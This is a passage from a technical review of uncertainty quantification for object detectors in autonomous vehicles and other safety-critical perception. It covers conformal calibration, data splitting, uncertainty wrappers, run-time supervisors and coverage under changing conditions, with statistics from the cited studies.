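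Several features of detectors make conformal training harder. A small change in the weights can cause non-maximum suppression to keep a different box, or the pairing rule to match an object with another box, so the loss jumps. An object without a box provides no error to learn from. A mini-batch may also contain too few objects for a finite margin. With 16 images and seven objects per image, half a mini-batch contains 56 objects. That is enough at α = 0.1, where a finite margin on four edges requires 39 matched boxes, but not at α = 0.01, where it requires 399.

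### The order of work

Whatever the training method, the guarantee depends on keeping calibration separate from everything before it. A developer can proceed as follows:

1. **Train** a detector, or take one that somebody else has trained.
2. **Fine-tune** it on images from the intended use, and train σ(x) if the margins will be scaled.
3. **Choose** between candidate models on validation images. Fix the error level, the pairing rule and the definition of error at this stage too.
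4. **Freeze** everything that affects the boxes, including the weights, the image resolution and the settings for non-maximum suppression.
5. **Calibrate** the threshold and margins on images that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. **Test** on further images, and measure recall, false alarms and box size as well as coverage.

The theorem doesn't require the last step, but it also doesn't rule out programming errors or limit the size of the boxes. If the developer returns to fine-tuning because the result is disappointing, the test images have influenced the design and can no longer provide an independent test.

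Splitting by frame is risky when the images come from video. Two frames filmed a few seconds apart can show the same signal from almost the same angle. If one is in the training set and the other in the calibration set, the calibration error will probably be smaller than on a new line. Assigning each recording entirely to one step is safer.

The error level has to be fixed early. An engineer who finds the boxes too large at 90% coverage might settle for 85%, but *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that changing the level after seeing the result invalidates the standard guarantee. One remedy it describes is to set aside separate data for choosing the level, which leaves less for training and calibration.

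### Why the calibration set should not choose the model

If a developer calibrates many detectors on the same images and keeps the one with the smallest margin, coverage can fall below the guaranteed level. The rank argument no longer applies because the developer chose the detector using the calibration errors but not the error on a new image.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured the effect with simulated regression data and a coverage target of 90%. With 100 calibration points, choosing between two models gave coverage of 88% to 90%, while choosing among 200 gave 82% to 87%. With 600 calibration points, choosing among 200 models gave 88% to 90%.

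They also quote a bound on the loss from earlier work by Yang and Kuchibhotla. If the calibration cases are independent draws, choosing among k models lowers coverage below the target by at most

(√(½ ln(2k)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n) / √n.

For four detectors and 2,000 calibration cases, the formula allows a coverage loss of about three percentage points. The actual loss is likely to be much smaller. For 200 models and 100 calibration cases, the formula allows a loss of almost 20 percentage points, but the loss in the simulations was at most eight. A developer who needs a guarantee still has to rely on this bound, which hardly depends on α. A loss of three points would lower a 90% guarantee to 87%. At α = 0.01, it would raise the permitted failure rate from 1% to 4%.

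The simplest remedy is to choose the model on one half of the held-out data and calibrate on the other. Liang and colleagues' ModSel-CP method instead uses all the held-out data for both steps, and restores the guarantee by treating the new case the same way as the held-out cases during selection. In a test on protein data with 400 models and 500 held-out points, uncorrected selection covered 88.1% of cases with intervals 13.56 units wide. Splitting the data covered 90.2% with a width of 14.44. ModSel-CP covered 89.9% with a width of 14.18, about 5% wider than uncorrected selection.

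For each image, a system might also choose among several calibrated detectors, such as one for day and one for night. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a way to recalibrate after such a choice. The method requires that, for a given image, the selection rule does not depend on the calibration data.

### Recalibration after an update

A margin describes the errors of one version of a detector. Retraining changes those errors, so the old margin has no guarantee for the new version. If the detector has improved everywhere, the old margin is wider than necessary. But a new version can have higher average precision and still make more of the rare large errors, which makes the old margin too small.

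A threshold can become outdated even if the boxes stay in the same place. Suppose calibration set the threshold at 0.30, and retraining then lowers every box's score by 0.10. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the new version is just as good at telling objects from background, but the old threshold now removes boxes that used to score between 0.30 and 0.40. Recalibration would lower the threshold to 0.20.

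Compressing a network to fit the computer in a vehicle slightly alters its outputs, and so does changing the image resolution. The developer should therefore calibrate the version that will actually run, on images processed the same way.

Recalibration takes little computation, since the software only has to run the new detector on the labelled images and sort the errors. Developers can reuse the same images if neither the images nor the results on them influenced the retraining. A developer can easily break this condition by collecting training images similar to the calibration cases with the largest errors, or by training on the calibration images themselves because they are the best-labelled ones available. In either case, the new version needs a fresh calibration set. Releasing an update only when its margin shrinks also uses the calibration data to select the model.

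### Dividing scarce labels

Every labelled image held back for calibration is one fewer for fine-tuning. More training data makes errors smaller, while more calibration data makes the long-run coverage of the chosen margin more predictable. If no two errors are equal, the standard deviation of that coverage between calibration sets is about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), where n is the number of calibration cases. At α = 0.1, this is 3 percentage points with 100 cases, 1.5 with 400 and 0.75 with 1,600. Halving the variation takes four times as many calibration labels, so beyond a certain point extra labels are more useful for training.

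Some earlier methods use half of the data for training and half for calibration. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024), a paper on predicting the time until an event such as death, describes the risk that this leaves the model with too little training data. It discusses using the validation set for calibration instead. This saves labels, but if the validation set has already been used to choose the model, coverage can fall short in the way Liang and colleagues measured.

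Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, derive the split between training and calibration data that gives the shortest intervals for several kinds of regression model. The best proportion depends on the model, including how quickly its error falls as training data increases, so equal halves are not best in general. They also show how to estimate the proportion from subsamples of the data. Their theory covers only predictions of a single number, but the same trade-off applies to detectors. A detector that already performs well on the intended images gains little from more fine-tuning, so the developer can reserve more labels for calibration. A detector that misses many objects needs the labels for training, because extra calibration cases would not help it find those objects.

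The developer can first work out how many calibration cases the guarantee needs, then set aside test data and use the rest for fine-tuning. With 2,000 labelled signals, for example, using 500 for calibration would give a standard deviation in coverage of about 1.3 percentage points at α = 0.1. Using another 500 for testing would leave 1,000 for fine-tuning.

Separate guarantees for each class require many more labels. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration cases per class, and some classes in their datasets had fewer. Eight classes would need about 8,000 labelled objects, and it may be impossible to find enough for the rare classes. The developer can let rare classes share a margin, but the guarantee then applies to the group and not to each class in it.

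Synthetic images can ease the shortage of real ones, since only the calibration data has to match the conditions of use. A developer can do much of the fine-tuning on synthetic images, as Zouzou and colleagues did for runways, and keep more of the real images for calibration and testing.

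## What does an uncertainty wrapper add, and does it escape the dependence?

Training and conformal calibration both change the output that reaches the rest of the system. An uncertainty wrapper only adds an upper bound on the probability of an error, and the rest of the system has to check whether that bound is low enough.

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, and Kläs, Jöckel and others at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, have developed it since. The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so engineers can add it to a finished product. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with the automotive firm IAV that added a wrapper to an existing component.

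Bandyszak, Jöckel and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering*, explain the idea with a traffic-sign recogniser built for Germany. Such a model misreads a few signs even in clear images, because its size and training data are limited. It misreads more in rain, in low sun or through a dirty lens. Its outputs are nearly useless in New York, which is outside its intended scope. The wrapper uses a decision tree to estimate errors from the model's limits and from poor images, and a separate check to cover use outside the scope.

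### From rain and blur to an upper bound

An engineer builds the tree as follows:

1. List the *quality factors*, which are conditions that affect the model and that the system can measure at run time. Rain, darkness and motion blur are typical examples. A factor can come from a sensor that the model itself does not use, such as a rain sensor.
2. Run the model on labelled data and record the quality factors for each case and whether the output was right.
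3. Train a decision tree on these records. The tree is a sequence of simple tests, such as whether the rain is heavy and whether the object is more than 15 metres away. Training chooses tests that separate cases with many failures from cases with few. The groups at the end are the *leaves*.
4. Pass a calibration set through the tree and count the cases and failures in each leaf. As in conformal prediction, these data must represent the conditions of use and stay out of training, here of the tree as well as the model.
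5. Compute an upper bound on each leaf's failure rate.

At run time, the system measures the quality factors, follows the tests to a leaf and attaches that leaf's bound to the output.

The bound allows for luck in the calibration set. Suppose that a leaf has n cases with k failures, and that the engineer wants 99% confidence. The bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only 1%:

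Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.01, summed over i = 0 to k.

With no failures in 1,000 cases, only the term for i = 0 remains. The equation becomes (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01, which gives p = 0.46%.

| Cases in the leaf | Failures | Observed rate | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 6.8% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 9.8% |

A tree with many small leaves distinguishes more conditions, but its bounds are looser.

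The table uses the exact (Clopper–Pearson) binomial interval. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, refer only to a "binomial proportion confidence interval". Their example requires fewer than 149 failures in 100,000 images to show, with 99.99% confidence, that a model's failure rate is at most 0.2%. The exact interval would allow 149 failures and the Wilson interval, a common approximation, would allow 147, so the example does not show which one they use. The choice makes little difference here, since the Wilson interval gives 0.54% and 6.9% for the first two rows of the table. The simplest textbook interval, based on the normal curve, would be unsuitable because it gives a bound of 0% for any leaf without failures.

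The 99% confidence applies to each leaf separately. With 20 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 20%. At 99.99% confidence, which some of the studies use, that chance is at most 0.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases in a leaf are independent, which video frames are not. Suppose the 1,000 cases without a failure are 25 frames from each of 40 approaches to a sign, and the frames of one approach either all fail or all succeed. The leaf then contains only 40 independent cases, and the bound rises from 0.46% to 10.9%. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, suspect a similar problem in their own results. They calibrated on 2.3 million blood cells from only 33 people, and some of the resulting ranges were too narrow.

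### The check on scope

The scope check estimates the probability s that the system is outside its intended scope. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside it, so Kläs and Sembach assume that every output there is wrong. If u is the bound from the leaf, the combined estimate is

u(1 − s) + s.

With u = 0.46% and s = 1%, the estimate is about 1.5%, so even a small doubt about the scope can add more to it than the errors of a good model. In New York, both s and the estimate are close to 1.

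A satellite position shows reliably whether a car is in Germany, but judging whether a scene resembles those in the development data is much harder. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes using statistical distances between data sets for this purpose. Kläs and colleagues recommend such out-of-scope detectors as a last line of defence, but they doubt that a numerical safety argument can rely on them. Engineers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms on in-scope data, but not what share of all out-of-scope situations it would catch.

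Studies have also tested the scope check less than the tree. Neither the blood-cell study nor the main traffic-sign study below included one, because all their data came from inside the scope.

### Traffic signs over several frames

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used 1,307 series of real images, each showing one German traffic sign as a car approaches it. Software added nine kinds of defect to the images, including rain, haze, a steamed-up lens and motion blur, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. The recogniser misread 7.89% of the test images. When the system took a majority vote over the frames seen so far, the error rate fell to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame.

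A vote across frames needs its own uncertainty estimate. Multiplying the frames' estimates would give too low a result, because a problem such as a dirty lens affects every frame. Groß and colleagues instead gave the tree extra factors that describe the series, such as the share of frames that agree with the vote and the total certainty of those frames. Every leaf had at least 200 cases, and the confidence level was 99.9%.

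They scored the estimates with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. *Overconfidence* is the part of the score that comes from estimates below the true failure rate.

| Output | Source of the estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
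| Vote | Ordinary wrapper, current frame | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product of all frames' estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Giving every case the same estimate, the overall failure rate p, produces a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.073 for single frames and 0.053 for the vote. The ordinary wrapper improves on this by only 9% for single frames, so the weather and lens conditions did little to separate right outputs from wrong ones. The time-series wrapper improves on it by 32%, mostly because disagreement between frames is a good sign that the output is wrong. Using the highest estimate so far is safe but gives a worse score than the constant estimate.

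In an earlier traffic-sign study, Jöckel and Kläs (2021) compared the wrapper with deep ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from several separately trained networks. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022), the wrapper was most useful under imperfect conditions, such as limited training data. The team that developed the method ran all these comparisons.

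### Jumps between leaves

A tree that tests whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away can give very different uncertainty estimates at 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Each is a valid average for its leaf, but a vehicle that reacts to the estimate might brake and release as the distance varies slightly around 15 metres.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs tried to smooth these jumps in a test on pedestrian detection. They recorded pedestrians crossing the road in the driving simulator CARLA and ran YOLOv3, a detector trained on COCO, on the images. They trained the tree on 1.2 million cases with evenly varied weather. They used another 400,000 cases, with weather drawn from ten years of German observations, for calibration and a further 400,000 for testing.

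The ordinary tree had a Brier score of 0.122 and almost no overconfidence. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored slightly better at 0.119, but its overconfidence was 0.059. Trees that divide a case between neighbouring leaves gave the smoothest estimates, but had worse Brier scores, from 0.136 to 0.163, and overconfidence of 0.076 to 0.108. The binomial bound for a leaf is based on a count of failures in one group of cases, so it does not cover an estimate blended from several leaves. For a safety function, the ordinary tree seems the better choice, even though its estimates jump between leaves. Gerber and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off that depends on the application.

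### One output with a bound, or a set with a fixed error rate

Suppose a camera photographs a speed-limit sign in the rain and the model answers "50". A wrapper might add an estimate that the answer is wrong in at most 7% of such cases. Conformal prediction would instead return a set of answers, such as "50, 60 or 80", built so that sets contain the right answer in 99% of all cases.

| | Conformal prediction | Uncertainty wrapper |
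|---|---|---|
| User chooses | Error level | Confidence level |
| Varies between cases | Size of the output | Estimated failure rate |
| Failure rate is an average over | All cases | The cases in one leaf |
| Effect of a weak model | Large boxes or long label lists | High estimates |

A leaf's bound also differs statistically from standard conformal coverage. It applies to the one calibration set the engineer has, and it requires independent cases rather than exchangeable ones.

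Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, tested both methods on estimating uncertainty for single outputs and on producing prediction sets. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single outputs, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. A combination of the two methods produced the best prediction sets, which adapted better to difficult inputs and had more even coverage across different kinds of input.

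An engineer could combine the methods for a detector by first calibrating the margins and then wrapping the corrected boxes, counting a box as a failure if it cuts off part of its object. If the margins cover 90% of detected objects overall, the wrapper's leaves might have failure rates of 5% on clear days and 30% in heavy rain. The wrapper would not improve the boxes in the rain, but the vehicle could slow down when they are unreliable.

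### Acting on the estimate

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways for a system to use such estimates. Its example is a vehicle following another in a platoon. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, which depends on how well the leader's tyres grip the road. Without a perception model, the designer must assume the best possible grip for the leader, since a leader that stops quickly leaves the follower the least room. A model that estimates the actual grip could allow a shorter gap, but if its estimate is too low, the gap will be too small.

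| | Fixed limit on uncertainty | Limit depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One value with its uncertainty | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| Many possible values, each with its uncertainty | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

The supervisor passes on the model's value if its uncertainty is within the limit, and otherwise replaces it with the worst-case value. The selector chooses the least cautious value whose uncertainty is within the limit.

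In an invented example, the leader drives at 90 km/h, and the model estimates a friction coefficient of 0.5, with a 20% chance that the true value is higher. The chance that it exceeds 0.7 is 0.5%, and it cannot exceed 1.0. The limit on uncertainty is 1%, so the supervisor rejects 0.5 and uses 1.0, which gives the leader a braking distance of 32 metres. The selector can use 0.7, which gives 46 metres and lets the follower drive about 14 metres closer. However, the selector needs a model or wrapper that supplies uncertainties for many values, and a basic wrapper supplies only one.

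The adaptive versions allow more uncertainty when an error would do less harm, such as at low speed. Groß and colleagues conclude that this improves performance, but they note that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 has a rule against dividing situations so finely that the safety requirements become too weak. If several uncertain values feed into one decision, they must share the limit, so each value triggers the fallback more often.

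A pedestrian detector has no convenient worst-case value. The most cautious assumption is that a person could be standing anywhere in the vehicle's path, so the fallback has to be an action such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a driver.

### What a weak model costs

A supervisor can hold a weak model and a strong one to the same limit on errors, but it will reject the weak model's outputs more often. In this invented example, the bounds come from the leaves of two wrappers, and the limit is 1%.

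| Conditions | Share of driving time | Bound, strong model | Bound, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Rain by day | 20% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Rain at night | 10% | 4% | 15% |
| Time in which the system uses the model | | 90% | 70% |

The outputs the system uses meet the limit with either model, but the system spends 30% of its time in fallback with the weak model, compared with 10% with the strong one. If the limit were 0.5%, the system could still use the strong model on clear days but could never use the weak one.

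The same effect appears in the time-series study by Groß and colleagues, where the lowest bound in any leaf was 0.72% and applied to 65.9% of the cases. A system with a limit of 0.72% would therefore go into fallback in about a third of cases, and one with a limit of 0.5% would always be in fallback. The lowest bound for the ordinary single-frame wrapper was more than twice as high, so a limit of 1% would have ruled out every output.

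More calibration data would hardly have changed this. The calibration set contained about 110,000 images, and if roughly two-thirds of them fell into that leaf, its bound was only about 0.1 percentage points above the observed failure rate. The developer needs a more accurate model or better quality factors to lower the bound.

A wrapper also works only if the model's failures depend on something the system can measure. If a model fails in 5% of cases whatever the weather, distance or light, every leaf has about the same failure rate, and the wrapper cannot find any conditions in which the model is safe to use.

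Kläs and colleagues calculate how much a run-time check can raise the error rate allowed for the model. In their example, a car may overlook a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and 0.05 percentage points of this are set aside for use outside the intended scope. Without a check, tests have to show that the model misses at most 0.15% of signs. If a run-time check flags 85 of 200 missed signs in a test, then at 99.99% confidence it catches at least 30% of missed signs, and the model may miss 0.15%/0.7, or about 0.21%, of signs. For a model that misses 1.5% of signs to be acceptable, the check would have to catch 90% of the misses. It would probably also flag many correct outputs, and the system would spend more time in fallback.

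A system with an uncertainty wrapper therefore still depends on the base model. As long as the bounds hold, the wrapper can prevent a weak model from lowering the reliability of the outputs that the system uses, but this makes the system available less often. A landing aid that often hands control back to the pilot is still useful, but a driverless vehicle that often stops in traffic is much less so, and the stops themselves can be dangerous.

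### Objects that never get a box

Most wrapper studies concern classification, where every input produces an output to which the wrapper can attach its uncertainty estimate. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no output for that pedestrian, so the wrapper has nothing to attach an estimate to.

The CARLA study did count missed pedestrians. A case was a failure if no predicted box reached an IoU of 0.25 with the pedestrian's true box, which came from the simulator. The failure rate was probably about 28%, based on the published variance. The recorded conditions included the pedestrian's distance and how much of the person was hidden, but a real car does not have these values for somebody it has failed to detect. Unless another sensor supplies them, the estimate can only be conditional, such as "a pedestrian 20 metres away in this rain would be missed in at most 30% of cases". Such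 an estimate can justify a lower speed, but it cannot be used to tell whether anybody is there.

The engineer can instead count each image as a failure if the detector misses at least one pedestrian. If this happened in 80 of 1,000 calibration images taken on rainy nights, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10% at 99% confidence. The system can use this estimate even when the detector outputs no boxes. However, the bound is the same for every image in the leaf, so it can identify dangerous conditions but not a particular missed person.

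The definition of failure also affects how reassuring the number looks. Suppose a recogniser misses 5% of stop signs in the rain and one image in 1,000 contains a stop sign. The output "no stop sign" is then wrong in only about 0.005% of images, because most images have no sign to miss. Kläs and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only on images that contain a stop sign.

The blood-cell study by Jöckel and colleagues shows when a wrapper can bound the number of misses. Their models classify each cell as belonging to a certain type or not, and the team built separate decision trees for positive and negative answers. Adding up the uncertainty estimates for all the negative answers gives an upper limit on the number of cells that the model wrongly left out. If 9,000 cells received a negative answer with an estimate of 0.5% each, the model missed at most about 45. This method needs a complete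 list of the objects to classify, which the laboratory instrument supplies for cells but a street camera does not supply for pedestrians.

Other run-time monitors check for missed objects directly. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes one that compares the two images of a stereo camera and tracks objects over time. If an object has a box in one image but not in the other, or disappears from its track, the monitor reports a possible miss. Another uses a separate network, trained on past failures, to mark the parts of an image where the main system has probably missed an obstacle.

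A warning from such a monitor has no statistical bound, but an engineer could use it as a quality factor. The tree could then separate images with a warning from images without one, and the calibration counts would give a bound for each group. The stereo monitor would not react to a pedestrian whom the detector misses in both stereo images and in every frame. Such misses would stay in the group without a warning and would raise its bound if they also occurred in the calibration data.

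## Does the guarantee hold in the conditions where the system operates?

A margin, a calibrated threshold and the bound in a wrapper's leaf all describe an average over cases like those in the calibration set. The average can be correct even if the detector fails in one condition, such as darkness. It can be wrong if the system operates in conditions that were missing from the calibration set or appeared there in different proportions.

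Suppose the corrected boxes enclose 95% of detected pedestrians by day but only 45% at night, and nights supply one tenth of the calibration data. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%,

so the system meets a 90% target while cutting off part of more than half the pedestrians it detects at night. If the operator then moves the vehicle to a delivery service that does half of its driving at night, coverage falls to 70%, although neither the detector nor the margins have changed.

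*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. Both groups could object to calling its error rate 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose forecasts hold for 95% of patients overall but possibly for none under 25.

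Such gaps also occur in real models. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) is about software that finds the part of a video matching a written query. With one base model, coverage was 87.9% overall but 75.2% in a group labelled "Long".

### Why no method can promise coverage for every image

The ideal guarantee would be at least 90% coverage for each image taken separately. Vovk, building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this guarantee without further assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, any method that provides it for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

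A camera almost never takes the same image twice, so the calibration set contains no other examples of the image the system is processing. Even very similar images could in principle have quite different errors. A method that must work for every distribution has to allow for this, so it cannot rule out any position for the true edge.

The same applies to labels. Vovk showed that each possible label must then be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With eight classes of road user and α = 0.1, the set would contain at least 7.2 labels on average.

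The result does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, because an engineer could calibrate on those repeats alone. If errors change smoothly between similar inputs, some methods approach coverage for each input as the amount of data grows, but they do not guarantee it for any finite calibration set.

Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, that coverage should be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the data. Setting the overall error level at αδ achieves this, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, its failure rate would be at most αδ/δ = α. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the data, overall coverage has to be 99%. With four separately calibrated edges, each margin then moves from about the 97.5th percentile of the errors to the 99.75th. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially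 better than this.

The requirement is so hard to meet because it covers every conceivable group, even a collection of unrelated images that happen to have large errors. Engineers usually care about groups they can name in advance, such as night scenes or distant pedestrians. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists later work that partly avoids the impossibility result by restricting the requirement to such groups.

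### A separate calibration for each condition

For groups named in advance, the remedy is *Mondrian* conformal prediction, which divides the calibration set by group and runs the usual procedure on each part. The margin for night images then comes only from errors on night images. Vovk proved that if all the cases are exchangeable, the error rate within each group is at most α.

In the day and night example, calibrating each group separately would widen the margins at night and probably narrow them by day. Coverage at night would also become less predictable. If 100 of 1,000 calibration boxes come from night images, the long-run coverage of the night margins has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Adding more conditions also divides the data further. Four kinds of weather, day and night, and three ranges of distance make 24 groups, and those with the most dangerous conditions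 may have the fewest images.

The system also has to know at run time which group a case belongs to. Timans and colleagues, who calibrated detectors by object class, handled this with label sets. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, used the model's own position estimate to choose the group. In their simulations, one robot follows another and must keep it within the camera's view. Position errors are larger near the edge of the view, so they calibrated several regions separately. Each calibration run contributes one number per region, the largest error made in that region. The robots kept their formation more often and more accurately than with one error bound for all regions. However, this system estimated the relative position of a single known robot and was not a general object detector.

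### A detector in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues calibrated a detector's confidence threshold separately for different kinds of weather. The work is still in progress, but its first results, from November 2026, show both benefits and drawbacks of this approach. The team used YOLOv8x trained on COCO, without further training, and applied conformal risk control with a 20% limit on the average share of objects missed per image.

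DAWN, one of their two datasets, contains real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. The other, BDD100K, includes driving at night.

| Images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Its own | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Calibrated on clear days | 28% to 36% | – |
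| BDD100K, night | Its own | Within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |

With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed more objects in fog than its budget allowed in 98% of 200 random splits. Fog makes up about 29% of the usable DAWN images. If the average miss rate over all weather was close to 20%, the detector must have missed only about 18% of objects in the other conditions, which kept the excess misses in fog from showing in the average.

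Separate thresholds solved this on DAWN with moderate drawbacks. At night on BDD100K, they kept misses within the budget only by letting through dozens of false boxes per image, which a vehicle could hardly act on. One reason may be that YOLOv8x has no matching box at any threshold for 11% to 18% of objects. At 18%, only two percentage points of the budget remain for missing objects with low scores, so the threshold has to be very low.

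Taylor and colleagues also compared setting a separate threshold for each weather condition with using one threshold for all conditions, based on a weighted total of misses and false alarms. The total with separate thresholds was between 2% lower and 3% higher. Calibrating by weather made misses more even across conditions but did little to improve the overall trade-off between misses and false alarms, which depends on how well the detector distinguishes objects from background in each condition.

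A vehicle that uses these thresholds must identify the weather. The team tried to do this from camera images but could not single out fog, where the common threshold had failed. If the vehicle misidentified the weather, it would apply the wrong threshold, and the guarantee does not account for that error.

The team's alternative rule, which keeps a box if its estimated probability of being real is high enough, needs no weather label. But it relies on probabilities learned from BDD100K, and these were too low in DAWN's fog, where 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9% were real. The rule would therefore discard some boxes in fog that it should keep.

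### When operating data differ from calibration data

Calibrating separately for each group, such as day and night, protects the coverage guarantee when the proportions of the groups change. If coverage is at least 90% by day and at least 90% at night, it is at least 90% for any mixture of the two. Separate calibration does not protect against a new camera or country, because these can change the errors within each group.

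*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested both kinds of change on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images. Coverage met its target on test images from the same source as the calibration set. It fell short both on images from a different source and when the researchers changed the class proportions. Coverage met the target again after they recalibrated on 1,000 labelled images from the new source. Similarly, the detector that Ries and colleagues ran on CODA kept its coverage because the calibration boxes also came from CODA.

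Recalibration needs labels, and labelling images from every new setting is expensive. Unlabelled images from the new setting cost almost nothing, but Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that such images are not enough in general for classifiers with a separate cut-off for each class.

Suppose the images from a new city contain many faint upright shapes at the roadside, and the model gives each a low probability of being a pedestrian. The shapes could be posts or people, and the unlabelled images are identical in both cases. But the cut-off for including the label "pedestrian" has to be much lower if the shapes are people. A rule that is safe in both cases must include the label for every such shape, which makes the prediction sets needlessly large if they are all posts.

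Han and colleagues propose using a labelled sample from the new conditions. For eight classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their method needs at least 55 labelled cases of each class to give a finite cut-off. They add that unlabelled images can suffice if the engineer has good reason to assume a particular relationship between the old and new data.

### Video frames are not separate cases

Video violates exchangeability even when the weather and the camera stay the same, because neighbouring frames have similar errors and would no longer do so if the frames were shuffled.

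Barber and Pananjady (2025) asked in *Predictive inference for time series* why split conformal prediction often works well on time series despite the dependence between observations. In their simulation, each error was the sum of several random shocks, most of which it shared with its neighbours. Coverage fell below the 90% target, and the shortfall appeared to be proportional to t/n, where t is the number of time steps over which errors depend on one another and n is the number of calibration points.

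They proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of series whose behaviour does not drift over time. To measure dependence, they compare the series with a rearranged version in which a different point comes last, after deleting a stretch of data to leave a gap. If dependence fades within the gap, the two versions have nearly the same distribution and coverage hardly suffers. For errors that depend on one another over 100 frames, or four seconds of ordinary video, and 10,000 calibration frames, t/n is 1%. An earlier bound was of the order of √(t/n), which is 10%. (Both figures leave out constants.)

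This is reassuring for a camera that watches one junction for months. A vehicle on a new road is different because its next frame does not continue the calibration recording. The whole drive needs to resemble the calibration drives, so the relevant sample size is the number of drives, not frames. The first railway study had 1,395 images but only 25 lines. To get a guarantee for a new line, an engineer would reduce each line to one error per edge. That would leave 25 cases, fewer than the 39 that four separate margins need at 90%.

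Dependence between frames also affects how failures are distributed. Coverage of 90% over many drives could come from a few bad frames in each drive or from every box failing in one drive out of ten. Averaging over several frames or waiting for the next one helps in the first case but not the second.

### Moving a threshold between conditions

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. They studied detectors for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and considered only cars. Each detector was an ensemble of four networks. The system kept a box only if at least three networks predicted it and its uncertainty was not above a threshold. The study used two measures of uncertainty. One increased with disagreement over the box's position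 and size, and the other increased with doubt about whether a car was there.

The threshold had to limit the share of accepted boxes in a frame that were false or badly placed, averaged over frames. This limit does not cover missed cars. Patel and Jung chose the threshold with Learn then Test, which allows at most a 5% chance of picking one that exceeds the limit in the condition where it was chosen. They then moved it unchanged between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the datasets KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. They used a confidence interval from separate test data to classify each result as meeting the limit, exceeding it or undecided.

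The first analysis treated every frame as an independent case and repeated the test on five random divisions of the data. Of the 240 outcomes, 168 were conclusive. A threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI exceeded a 1% limit in all five divisions. Two of the thresholds moved between near and far exceeded it in some divisions, and no threshold moved between clear weather and rain exceeded it in any.

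The team also included a looser limit of 10%, only for exploration. Shifts from near to far and from clear weather to rain exceeded this limit in at least four of five divisions for at least one of the uncertainty measures. Shifts in the opposite directions never exceeded it.

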